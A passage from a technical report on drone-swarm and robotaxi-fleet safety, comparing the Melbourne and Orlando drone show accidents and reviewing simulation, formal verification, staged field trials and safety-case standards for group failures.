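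| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | Computer loses contact with almost 400 drones | None |

Units need the same care as times. The ATSB's list of wind readings includes a gust of 29 knots at 17:54, nearly twice the limit. In its summary of the recording, the pilot mentions gusts of 29 km/h at about the same time, almost exactly the limit. If both entries refer to the same gust, one has the wrong unit. The decision to continue looks much more reckless if the gust was 29 knots.

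### Why the drones fell

As the swarm climbed and moved over the water, the wind speed shown on the screen rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so at 18.5 m/s it is about five times the force at the limit. The drones leaned into the wind at full throttle, some by as much as 53°. At that angle, only 60% of a drone's thrust points upwards, so it needs thrust of about 1.7 times its weight to stay at the same height.

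The figure of 18.5 m/s is only an estimate. The software calculates wind speed from each drone's tilt, motor speed and position error, and displays the highest value in the swarm. Gusts of 13 to 15 m/s recorded at Essendon Airport, about 11 km away, independently support the finding that the wind was far above the limit.

The ATSB also looked for other explanations. False satellite signals would have shifted the drones' reported positions, but the positions on the control screen matched the camera footage. A hijacker would have had to send commands, but the pilot's actions or the drones' own logic explained every command in the recording. Drones that had accepted new target positions would also probably not have reported that they were off target.

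The last part of the sequence is less certain. The ATSB's summary attributes most of the losses to drones entering failsafe modes and descending, but its analysis relies on Damoda's explanation that they were trying to hold position and descended because they lacked lift. Most were still in hold mode when the computer lost contact. They may have lost contact because they hit the water, or lost contact first and then landed automatically. The logs of the sunken drones might have shown which happened, but divers never found 191 of them.

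It is also unknown how many drones fell because of collisions. The cameras recorded drones from the upper layers dropping onto others, but the wind alone could have brought down most of those that fell.

### The wind reading on the screen

The screen showed the wind speed in its top right corner throughout the flight, but neither crew member knew it was there. Damoda had added this reading in a software version that the operator received around April 2023 with a second batch of drones. The operator gave no formal training on the new version and had no way of checking that every pilot had learned its features. At least one other pilot in the company knew about the reading. The company's rules allowed up to two years between a pilot's proficiency checks.

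The pilot also had to raise the show to clear a boat's mast in the swarm's path, a procedure the pilot had never done before. This took 18 of the last 30 minutes, though ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the software and site could have done it in about five. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and the company's new chief executive were waiting for the show. ATSB concluded that this pressure probably contributed to the decision to launch. The pilot answered "terrified" to the final checklist's item on pilot confidence, but the crew launched anyway, so the item did not work as a barrier.

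The software had no sound, flash or pop-up to warn that the wind was above the limit. The ATSB classed this as a factor that increased risk but not as one that contributed to the accident, because nobody could determine whether an alert would have drawn the crew's attention to both the wind reading and the fact that it was over the limit. An alert could still have helped. The software already had pop-ups for failed commands, which the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. A similar pop-up for wind would have been hard to miss, and it could have appeared about 35 seconds before the drones left the launch area. The pilot told investigators that seeing the reading would probably have led to ending the show.

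The crew saw the position errors. By around 18:31:10, about 123 drones, a quarter of the swarm, had reported being out of position. But the software treated each error as something to monitor and required action only if that drone drifted further. This is reasonable for one drone but not for a hundred, because so many errors at once point to a shared cause. A rule that stopped the move whenever more than 5% of the drones were out of position would have triggered at least half a minute before the move began. To choose the threshold, an operator needs to know how many drones are out of position during uneventful shows.

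In July 2025 Damoda was still considering an alert, according to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025). Damoda later told ATSB that a release on 20 April 2026 would include a pop-up warning, and ATSB closed the issue three days later.

The operator's wind plan allowed the pilot to send up one drone to test conditions in the show area, and ATSB thought it highly likely that this would have revealed the danger earlier. But the option was in an attachment that the crew did not consult, and it was not on either of their checklists. The operator has since introduced a procedure for checking the wind at show height, according to ATSB's *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone*.

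### Orlando's wrong starting point

A weather station near the Orlando show recorded wind of only 6 knots, or about 3 m/s, so wind is an unlikely cause. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a series of technical problems that the crew rushed to fix before the show. About five drones did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults, leaving 498 that showed green.

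At take-off, the layers of drones did not rise evenly. The drones then shifted position and height for the first picture, and some collided. Many drones fell, and one flew at speed towards the audience. Investigators found that the crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths. The show was also rotated by 7°, and the geofence, the boundary that drones must not cross, had a 5-metre buffer instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

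The NTSB published its final findings in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the probable cause was that the pilot failed to place the centre of the show over the launch site. The programmed centre was about 5 metres off, which made the software assign drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. If the other two were the ones removed after the reboot, this mismatch did no harm in the air.

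An analyst with only the preliminary report might have blamed the accident mainly on the unsent file. The final findings, as WDBO describes them, put the centre error first. The two errors may be connected, since drones that missed the final file could have been flying an older plan. The late reboot may also have caused the crew to miss a step, but this is an inference from the order of events.

The rotation mattered more for the crowd than for the launch. At 10 metres from the pivot, a 7° turn shifts a drone by about 1.2 metres, which is easy to overlook on a launch grid. At 150 metres, it shifts a drone by 18 metres, which is how much closer the show moved to spectators, according to WDBO. The wrong geofence setting allowed drones to stray another 4 metres. News 6's *Drones that fell during Orlando drone show* (2024) reports that the contract required the drones to stay above the lake at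 a safe distance from the crowd.

Several barriers could have stopped this sequence. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements, the operator, had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. A settings file that every laptop loads automatically would have prevented that. A second person could have compared the programmed centre and heading with the launch site, but the company had no formal process for this. Software could also make the comparison, because the drones report their positions before take-off. After a reboot, each drone could send back a short code calculated from its flight file, and the launch button could stay locked until all the codes matched the final plan.

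The uneven take-off was the last warning. If the drones had paused in their layers until the pilot confirmed the layers were correct, the pilot could have stopped the show before the first picture. But some paths had already crossed during take-off, so a pause might not have prevented every collision.

Sky Elements told the NTSB that it now allows more time for setup, gives its pilots more training and requires a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the settings. The verification is probably the most valuable change, because trained pilots with plenty of time still make mistakes.

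### Comparing the two accidents

| | Melbourne | Orlando |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Wind above the drones' limit | Wrong show centre and heading; final flight paths not sent |
| Spread by collision | Upper drones fell onto lower ones; share of losses unknown | Drones on crossing paths hit one another |
| Operator's information | Wind on the screen without an alert; many position errors | Drones showed green; layers rose unevenly |
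| Options once airborne | Hold failed in the wind; mass recall risked collisions | Pausing took several steps; pilot continued |
| Safety distance | 47 to 54 m, when the rules required at least 70 m | Show 18 m closer to the crowd; geofence buffer 4 m too large |
| Drones lost or recovered damaged | 427 of 500 | About 48 of 498 |

Each accident began with a cause that affected many drones. In Melbourne, a single drone would have struggled in the same wind, so a test flight would have helped. In Orlando, a single drone could have flown the wrong path without hitting anything, so a test with one drone might have missed the danger unless someone had also checked its position. The night before the Melbourne show, a hover test with ten drones did reveal that the programmed launch location was wrong, and the crew corrected it.

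The number of drones lost is a poor guide to the danger. The Melbourne show lost far more drones than the Orlando show, but most fell into a harbour that had been cleared of boats. The safety distance in Melbourne was still too short. A drone falling from the planned height of 126 metres takes at least five seconds to land, and each extra 8 m/s of wind can carry it about 40 metres further in that time. The ATSB calculated that wind at twice the limit would require a safety distance of more than 100 metres, about double what the pilot had set.

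A single faulty drone can also travel beyond the safety distance. In Durham, England, one of 540 drones climbed to 196 metres in March 2025, probably because vibration from a worn motor had corrupted its height estimate. Its motors cut out when it left the geofence, and it landed 50 metres beyond the edge of a 60-metre safety zone, according to a summary by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025). The failure was individual and left the other drones unaffected, but a show with 540 drones has 540 chances of such a fault, so its safety distance has to allow for a drone that flies higher than planned.

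### Holding, recalling or continuing

Once a swarm is in trouble, the pilot has to decide quickly whether to hold it in place, recall it, let it continue or land it where it is. Each option depends on something that the original fault may have taken away.

Holding position works if the drones can determine their location and have enough power to stay there. It worked near Bath, England, on 16 May 2023 (date from the Aviation Safety Network). CHIRP's *Collision during swarming* recounts that several drones in a test flight of 638 strayed from formation on their way home, and that an emergency hold stopped the whole swarm. The pilot then recalled the swarm, but the same drones strayed again during the descent. The batteries were running low, so the crew landed the swarm in order of altitude. Three drones had broken arms. The hold gained time but used battery charge and did not remove the fault.

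In Melbourne, the order to hold position reached the drones at about the time the wind peaked. The wind was already too strong for them to hold, so obeying the order meant using full power without being able to stay in place.

A mass recall is dangerous if the drones cannot detect one another, as in Melbourne, because they all fly home at once along paths that may cross. A swarm of 500 has 124,750 possible pairs. If one pair in 10,000 would collide during a mass recall, the pilot should expect about 12 collisions. Recalling 20 groups of 25, one group at a time, leaves 6,000 pairs flying home together and reduces the expected number of collisions to 0.6. At 20 seconds per group, this takes just under seven minutes. Fifty groups of ten would reduce the number to about 0.2 but take nearly 17 minutes, and the Melbourne drones had batteries for a show of only 16 to 18 minutes. These estimates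 assume that the returning drones do not hit those still waiting, so the lowest ones should usually go first.

The Orlando pilot told the NTSB that continuing was safest for the audience and the aircraft, given the steps needed to pause the show, the difficulty of recovering drones in the air and the flight paths already set. The remaining drones finished without further incident. This supports the decision but does not prove it was right, because nobody knows what a pause would have done. Continuing also kept about 450 drones flying in a show that was 18 metres too close to the crowd, an error the pilot probably didn't know about.

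Continuing makes more sense when the cause of the trouble has passed. In Orlando, the worst crossings seem to have happened near the start, and the surviving drones may have had clear paths afterwards. In Melbourne, the route then led into stronger wind. The best chance to stop came earlier, while the drones were still above the launch site. Landing them then might have damaged some but saved most of the rest, though the ATSB did not test this. The operator has since added several points during launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

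An operator can work out these choices before the show. For each stage of the flight, the crew needs to know what lies below the drones and which order to give if the wind rises, positions become unreliable or the radio link fails. The crew should be able to give the order with a single action. In Melbourne, the pilot lost five seconds because no drones were selected when the first command was sent.

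### What a swarm that decides for itself would have to record

We can learn little from scripted shows about swarms whose members choose their own movements. The Melbourne software could flag any drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position. But in a swarm that follows local rules, a drone that turns aside may be faulty or may be responding correctly to a neighbour.

To reconstruct a swarm accident, an analyst needs to know what each robot sensed, which messages it received and what it decided. The robots' clocks also have to agree closely. If a robot is moving at 10 metres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second shifts its apparent position by a metre, which can make it look as if the wrong robot turned first. With complete records, the analyst can replay the event in simulation, remove one message or sensor error, and check whether the collision still happens.

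The amount of data is manageable. If each of 500 robots records 100 bytes ten times a second, a ten-minute flight produces about 300 megabytes, though camera images would add far more. Sending copies to the ground preserves the records of robots that sink, but only while the radio link works, so each robot should also keep its own log in a memory unit that survives a crash and is easy to find.

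## Searching for unexpected group behaviour before deployment

Investigators can use good records to explain a group failure after it happens. To find one before deployment, testers have to run many robots together, because testing one robot for longer never produces interactions between robots.

### How fast joint situations multiply

Suppose each robot can be in one of s states, such as driving, waiting at a junction or asking for help. A group of k robots then has s^k joint states. With ten states each, three robots have 1,000 joint states and 200 robots have 10^200. If the robots are identical, testers can ignore which robot is which and count only how many are in each state, but 200 robots still have about 1.8 × 10^15 combinations. Checking them all at a million a second would take about 56 years, and the count leaves out position, speed and timing.

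Timing alone can decide whether a fault appears. Limsila, Sharma and Garcia (2025), in *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms*, studied three robots that search for an object and carry it away together. The robot that finds the object plans a path for each of them. The design assumes only one robot finds it at a time. If two detect it at the same time, both take charge, and the design does not define what happens next. Each robot follows its program correctly, so a test of one robot would never reveal the flaw.

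The flaw appeared in simulation, but it appeared more often on physical robots, whose timing varied far more. For example, going from detecting an object back to idling took 129 ± 3 milliseconds in simulation and 1,698 ± 1,414 milliseconds on the physical robots.

### Simulating the whole fleet

The cheapest method is to run many copies of the real driving or flight software in one simulated city. The simulation must also include everything the robots share, such as the mobile network, the server and the remote assistants. If simulated assistants answer instantly, the simulation cannot reproduce events like those during the San Francisco blackout.

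Testers should vary density, delay and outages together, because a failure may occur only under a particular combination. Five densities, four network delays and six kinds of outage make 120 combinations, or 2,400 runs with 20 random starts each. If each run takes ten hours on one computer, 100 computers can finish them in ten days. Feeding the cars a list of nearby objects instead of camera images reduces the computation per run but hides any faults in the cars' vision, so some runs should use full simulated sensors.

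Whether a larger fleet appears safer can depend on how risk is measured. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) simulated up to 5,000 drones flying to random destinations with noisy sensors and delayed reactions. They counted a collision whenever two drones came closer than a set distance. Increasing the fleet from 100 to 5,000 drones at the same density raised the total number of collisions, which is what people on the ground would care about, about 270-fold. Collisions per drone rose about fivefold. Yet the公 paper's measure of collision risk fell to about a ninth, because it divides collisions by the number of possible pairs of drones, which rose about 2,500-fold.

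Simulation also allows testers to break one robot on purpose. *RoboFACTS* (2026) describes trials with 5, 10 or 20 simulated robots, in which one robot could have an outdated position, the wrong mission or a lost connection, or could fail to move at all. Automatic checks then had to identify the faulty robot. In five trials they also flagged a second robot, three times because a ground robot on the wrong mission had pushed its neighbour. Group size made no clear difference to the checks, but the trials did not test much larger fleets, such as 200 robots.

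A simulation is useful only if it resembles reality, which is a concern in the industry. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked five practitioners at a carmaker to rate 12 open questions about testing automated driving. The question of how to validate a simulator scored 4.2 out of 5, near the top. The question of how much testing is enough when several vehicles interact scored 2.8, joint last. A larger group of 21 practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though perhaps more relevant in large fleets. These priorities suit a company whose cars mostly meet human drivers better than a robotaxi operator, whose depots are full of identical cars.

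### Steering the simulation towards failure

When failures are rare, most random runs will not produce one. An automated search uses the result of each run to choose the next. It needs a score that measures how close a run came to failure, because a count of failures would nearly always be zero and could not guide the search.

The deadlock search by Cheng and colleagues gives each run a score between 0 and 1, where lower means closer to deadlock:

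score = ½ × (1 − crossings / path segments) + ½ × (closest conflict / scale)

The first half falls as the cars' paths cross more often. For the second half, at each place where paths cross, the program adds the gap between two cars' arrival times, in seconds, to both cars' speeds there, in metres per second. It treats the smallest sum as the closest conflict. Adding seconds to speeds has no physical meaning, but it gives a low score to two slow cars that arrive together, which is what the search needs.

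One loop works as follows, with numbers invented for the example:

1. The program picks a saved scenario with six cars, whose paths consist of 100 segments and cross ten times. In the closest conflict, one car arrives after 8 seconds at 5 metres per second and another after 12 seconds at 3. The conflict is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. With a scale of 20, the score is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75.
2. It changes the scenario. Here it starts the early car two seconds later and the late car two seconds earlier. It can instead add a car on a new route, and is more likely to do so when the score is high.
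3. It runs the new scenario. Both cars arrive after 10 seconds and slow down for each other, to 2 and 1 metres per second. The conflict is now 3 and the score is 0.525.
4. It looks for a closed loop of waiting cars. If it finds one, it saves the scenario as a failure.
5. If there is no loop, it compares the scores. Since 0.525 is lower than 0.75, it keeps the new scenario as a starting point for later loops.

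For a whole fleet, the score could be the largest number of cars stopped in traffic lanes at once, plus the number waiting for an assistant. The goal of the search would be to raise this score.

Cooperating robots behave differently on each run, so a fixed test script may miss the critical moment. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and Huang, 2026) proposes a language for tests that select their next step while the robots are running. Such a test could wait until two robots reach the same doorway before cutting their radio link.

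The strongest evidence that search finds failures that ordinary tests miss comes from drone traffic. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a cloud system that coordinates many drones and corrects most problems automatically. The remaining failures often come from interactions among several drones rather than from one broken part. The researchers trained a model on records of earlier stress tests to choose a drone and a disturbance at each step, such as a degraded network or an obstacle, while a filter removed impossible choices.

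In over 700 hours of simulation, in two regions absent from the training data, the model produced nearly nine times as many high-risk scenarios as expert-guided tests and exposed failures at more than seven times the rate. Engineers had already used the expert-guided tests to find and fix faults in the system, so the failure ratio overstates how much faster the search would be on an untested system. But it shows that faults remained after the usual tests had stopped finding them.

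The model did better than the experts because it introduced new disturbances before the system had recovered from earlier ones, not because it was better at choosing dangerous disturbances. In one region, two of the four kinds of disturbance made up 78% of its choices, so it may have missed faults that depend on the other two.

A search can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure will happen. Subset simulation, one of the methods that Song and colleagues review, estimates this frequency by dividing a rare failure into steps. Suppose one run in ten reaches three stopped cars, one in ten of those goes on to reach five, and two more steps, each with the same one-in-ten chance, lead to ten. The probability of ten stopped cars is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per step, the 4,000 runs can at best be as precise as about 280,000 ordinary runs.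 The practitioners already used similar methods but found them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

### Proving a property for every case

Formal verification can prove that a simplified model of the robots always follows a stated rule, such as "two robots never both take charge", instead of testing a sample of cases. A program called a model checker explores every state the model can reach and reports any that breaks the rule.

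Limsila and colleagues describe each robot only by the events the others can observe, which keeps the model small. Their method finds the event that leads to the conflict and adds a negotiation at that point. The robot highest on a shared list takes charge once all the others acknowledge it. After this change, they saw no conflict in simulation or on the physical robots, where the negotiation took about a tenth of a second. However, a robot that stopped working during the negotiation might leave the others waiting for its acknowledgement, and the experiments did not cover that case.

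The number of joint states limits this method too. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), a checker verified a swarm model with one or two robots in under a second but did not finish with three within its 60-second limit. In one setting, the checker took 2 search-tree steps for one robot, 18 for two, and more than 12,000 for three before time ran out. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reduces the number of states by recording the robots' positions relative to one another, but its example has only three robots on an eight-by-eight grid.

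Checking a small group can sometimes show whether all larger groups will behave as required. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a procedure for finding a "cutoff", a group size beyond which adding members cannot change the result of the check. But some systems have no cutoff, and no procedure can solve the general problem. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, proved a similar limit for robots moving round a ring of any size. A program can always decide whether the robots are safe if they act in step, but if each acts at its own pace, as real robots do, this can be decided for only some algorithms.

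Formal proof is best suited to small, critical rules, such as who goes first at a junction or how a fleet accepts a new map. Proving a rule correct doesn't show that the camera, radio or brakes will work. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) concludes that high confidence in swarm software requires several specialised tools.

### Field trials with rising numbers

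Field trials are the only method that includes the real hardware, but they are also the most expensive, and they are rare. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and similar systems. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% used more than three drones.

Their own trial used eight drones with no central computer to keep them apart. Every half second, each drone calculated a box enclosing everywhere it could be in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground crew gave the all-clear. The boxes are deliberately too large, so in theory the method can raise false alarms but cannot miss a collision.

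To test this, the crew flew the drones at one height and ordered them all to the same point. The drones detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and avoided every collision. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a miss is 2.1%. But Phillips and colleagues also give 140 as the total number of individual drone flights, and the whole swarm flew together only six times. Drones in the same flight share conditions, so the effective sample for the swarm may be closer to six. A sample of six gives an upper bound of 39%.

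Whether the theory held depended on how quickly the drones' small computers could run the program. The original version was too slow, so the team simplified and rewrote it. In the first phase of flights, calculating a box still took up to 16 milliseconds instead of the 5 allowed, because the program started another refinement of the box whenever any time was left, without checking that it could finish. In the second phase, the program first estimated how long the next refinement would take, and the longest calculation time fell to 5.3 milliseconds.

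The radio was a bigger problem. The simulator had assumed a perfect network, but outdoors only about 60% of the messages arrived, typically after 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Five messages give a 99% chance that at least one arrives, since 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99, provided that the losses are independent. For all five to have a chance of arriving before a collision four seconds away, the interval between them can be at most

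(4 − delay) / 4

With a delay of half a second, the longest allowable interval between messages is about 0.9 seconds, so sending one every half second is enough. The published formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which would allow 1.1 seconds. The fifth message would then be sent after the collision. In the second phase, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds. If every message were that slow, only three could arrive in time, the chance would fall to 94%, and the last would arrive with almost no time left to brake.

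The drones' computers could in theory process boxes from nearly 4,000 drones, but the radio network would fail long before that. Each drone sends two messages a second over a shared network, so eight drones produce 16 messages a second and 200 drones would produce 400.

Trials should add robots in stages. The group behind Balázs's simulations flew 30 drones, then a flock of 52, and then 100 on separate routes within a circle of radius 125 metres. At each stage, testers should compare the growth in incidents with the growth in the number of robots. Faults in individual robots rise in proportion to the number of robots, while faults between pairs can increase up to fourfold when that number doubles.

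Overloads are harder to foresee. Suppose that ten remote assistants each need a minute per answer and each car asks for help every 15 minutes. With 100 cars there is almost no wait, but with 200 the average wait is four minutes. An operator can discover this problem while the fleet still has 100 cars by halving the number of assistants on duty.

### Can anyone engineer emergence?

All these methods assume that testers can say which group behaviour they want or fear. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, treats a swarm's group behaviour as something to design. No two robots are identical, because their batteries, sensors and motors differ. Hunt proposes choosing the spread of such differences on purpose, for example by making a few robots bold and the rest cautious. Tests would progress from single traits to a rehearsal of the whole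 mission, and the designer would adjust the mixture along the way. The proposal still needs trials, but it points to a weakness in fleet simulations, which often run identical copies of a robot. Differences between real robots can break ties that would otherwise cause deadlock, or cause problems that identical copies never have.

Vega and Nowzari argue that emergence depends on the observer. Six objects moving in a circle may look like a coordinated group until a closer view shows that they are parts of one rotating wheel. Two people watching the same robots can disagree about whether anything has emerged, depending on how closely they look, how much they include and what they already know. Other researchers hold that whether a group property is emergent does not depend on what anyone knows about it.

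Much of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. In this report it means behaviour that arises from interactions, which designers can aim for and test for. If it meant surprise, nobody could design it, because a surprise can't be planned. The argument about observers still matters for testing, because a test detects only the harms that its measurements can show. For example, if eight of 200 moving cars stop outside a hospital, the fleet's average speed falls by just 4%. Testers should therefore measure individual cars, streets and the whole city, and keep the raw position data so that they can calculate new measures later.

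### A test plan for 200 vehicles

Suppose an operator wants to launch 200 robotaxis in a city that can tolerate at most ten stopped in traffic lanes at once. The thresholds below are examples, and the operator and the city would have to agree on the actual values.

| Simulated scenario | Quantities to record | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | Cars standing in lanes at once, by street and in total | At most 3 |
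| Mobile network down for 1, 10 or 60 minutes | Cars standing in lanes; time until the last one clears | At most 10; all clear within 15 minutes of the network returning |
| Blackout with every traffic light dark | Requests per minute; waits for an assistant; cars standing in lanes | Urgent requests answered within 30 seconds; at most 10 cars |
| False road closure sent to every car | Cars on the busiest diversion; time to withdraw the message | At most 10 cars held up; withdrawn within 5 minutes |
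| Whole fleet returning to a depot with one entrance blocked | Each car's progress; closed loops of waiting cars | No loop lasting over 2 minutes |

The operator runs each version of each scenario 299 times. If no run breaks the scenario's threshold, the chance of failure in that simulated scenario is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The operator repeats the runs with 300 cars to check whether a fleet slightly larger than planned would cause an overload. The operator then uses an automated search to look for ways to break the same thresholds, and repeats the full set of runs after every repair. The operator also uses a model checker to check the rules for right of way and for accepting closures, and string-stability tests to check cars that travel in line.

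On the street, the fleet grows from 10 cars to 25, 50, 100 and 200, with at least two weeks at each size. If each car makes one blocking stop every 500 hours, 50 cars driving around the clock for two weeks would make about 34, which is enough to check the assumed rate to within about a third. With 200 such cars and 15-minute stops, four stops would overlap by chance only about once in two years, so the operator should pause the expansion if this happens. At the 100-car stage, the operator should also run the drill with half the assistants, and measure how many messages arrive and how late the slowest are.

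This plan would still miss a lot. It tests outages one at a time, but 12 possible outages make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. It provides little evidence about encounters with other companies' cars or the effects of a software update released after the tests. An error in the simulator could hide the same fault in all 299 runs. There is also no agreed standard for when to stop testing. Song and colleagues selected 17 papers from 1,389, of which 16 were about generating difficult scenarios and only one was about how complete the tests are.

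The staged trial will probably not include a real citywide blackout either. Even if the fleet gets through its first blackout without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure in the next one is still 95%.

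## Writing the safety case for a fleet

Tests like those planned for the 200 robotaxis give an operator logs, trial results and a list of repaired faults. Someone still has to judge whether this evidence justifies putting the fleet on the road. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement so that others can check it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "no more than ten of our cars will stand in traffic lanes at once during a power cut". The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. The evidence might be a simulation, a track test or a log from an earlier outage. Assumptions are conditions that the argument relies on without proof, such as the mobile network continuing to work.

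In a fleet's safety case, several claims often rest on the same assumption. Suppose a safety case has five necessary sub-claims, and each holds in 99% of power cuts. If they fail independently, all five hold in about 95% of power cuts, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. But if three of them need the mobile network, and the network fails in one power cut in five, the main claim fails in at least 20% of power cuts, even if each sub-claim did well in tests with the network running.

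Whoever writes the case may also look only for evidence in its favour. Waymo gives the writing to safety experts who did not develop or run the tests, and has a third, internal reviewer check the result for bias (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025).

### What the road-vehicle documents cover

UL 4600, the main standard for safety cases of this kind, lists topics that a safety case must address. Its third edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard's scope covers a vehicle that is "individual or part of a team such as a platoon", according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel together, so a claim about string stability would fit. The wording does not clearly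 cover robotaxis that drive separately and share only a server and some remote assistants, and it includes no claim about many of them failing together.

An operator can close that gap by making the whole service the subject of the safety case, as Waymo does. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) argue that "a thorough assessment can only happen at the service level", which includes dispatching, roadside crews and remote assistance. They divide hazards into three groups: those built into the vehicle, such as a sensor's blind spot; those that arise from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those that arise from running the service. An overloaded team of remote assistants belongs in the third group, but most of the paper's examples come from the second.

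The 2023 method assesses the risk from driving hazards at two levels, by a car's behaviour in a particular situation and by rates over many miles. Both assessments can miss a mass stoppage, because each car may behave acceptably while the yearly rate hardly changes.

The 2025 paper gives twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software. The closest to a group claim is "impeded progress", which compares the rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving with targets. Waymo adjusts the targets to the planned size of the fleet but has not published them. These rates, like crash rates, can hide a mass stoppage. If 1,200 cars each make one 15-minute stop every 500 hours, they stand still for a total of 5,256 hours a year. A hundred cars blocking a city for two hours would add 200 hours, or 4%, so an operator with a 10% margin would still meet its target.

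Another criterion covers monitoring after launch and allows for "complete or partial suspension of the Service". None of the twelve published criteria limits how many cars may fail at once, although Waymo's unpublished safety case may do so. Waymo also caps the fleet's total mileage when it approves a release, which limits overall exposure but not the number of cars in one district at any one time.

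A month before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and watched the remote assistants at work for several days, and found that both programmes followed industry best practice. They were checking Waymo's processes, and the announcement mentions no test of how many requests the assistants could answer at once, so the blackout does not prove them wrong. An operator needs evidence from a load test to claim that its remote assistance has enough capacity for an emergency.

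### What the drone rules cover

Many civil drone operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA, whose version 2.5 dates from May 2024, grades an operation by its risk and sets stricter requirements for higher grades. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) assign SAIL IV, the medium-risk grade, to a search beyond the pilot's sight over thinly populated land. They describe no SORA requirement about many drones failing from one cause, and they took the numerical targets for their swarm from civil aviation.

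According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, most commercial operators in the United States still need an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight, under rules known as Part 107. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a replacement for routine flights, Part 108. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and that the White House had been reviewing it since July. It had not been published by 3 December.

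Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* lists the main subjects of the FAA's proposal as flight operations, aircraft standards, separation, operator authorisations and cybersecurity. Simultaneous failures are not on that list, though requirements under those headings might reduce them. The proposal also provides for outside companies to supply services such as drone traffic management. If many drones depend on one such company, a safety case should cover the failure of its service, as it should for anything else the drones share.

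### What the swarm guidance covers

The clearest group-level claims come from guidance for laboratory swarms. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method for assuring machine learning so that it covers emergent behaviour. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, designing the behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument that makes up the safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that existing robot standards deal with individual machines, and that none of the newer guidance they reviewed, including UL 4600, targets swarms.

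Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. The requirements include these limits:

| What the requirement covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Robots standing still outside the delivery area | Under 10% of the swarm |
| Longest time any robot may stand still there | 100 seconds |
| Robots asking trained staff for help at once | Fewer than 5 |
| Increase in stationary robots when half the swarm has motor faults | Under 10% |
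| Increase in stationary robots when a tenth of the swarm cannot communicate | Under 10% |

The last two rows contain the kind of claim missing from the road and drone documents. Each states a limit on how much the group is affected when many robots are faulty at once. The motor fault is also a partial failure, stopping only half of a robot's wheels.

The numbers are only examples. One safety expert reviewed the requirements, and the researchers tested nearly all of them in a simulated room four metres square, although the swarm is meant for events with up to 10,000 people. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) later used requirements based on AERoS to verify a swarm's behaviour.

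A percentage limit also works badly for a larger fleet. Ten per cent of 20 robots is two, but of 1,200 robotaxis it is 120, enough to block a city centre. For vehicles on public roads, the limit should be a number of vehicles in a given place. If there is a limit on requests for help, a robot that may not ask is still stuck and needs somewhere safe to wait.

### A drone swarm designed on paper

Giacomossi and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, applies the methods of civil aviation to a search-and-rescue swarm. It starts by setting a target for each hazard.

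| Hazard | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Several drones collide with one another or the ground | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| Someone takes control of the swarm without permission | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| One drone crashes out of control | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of the command link | Below 10⁻⁵ |

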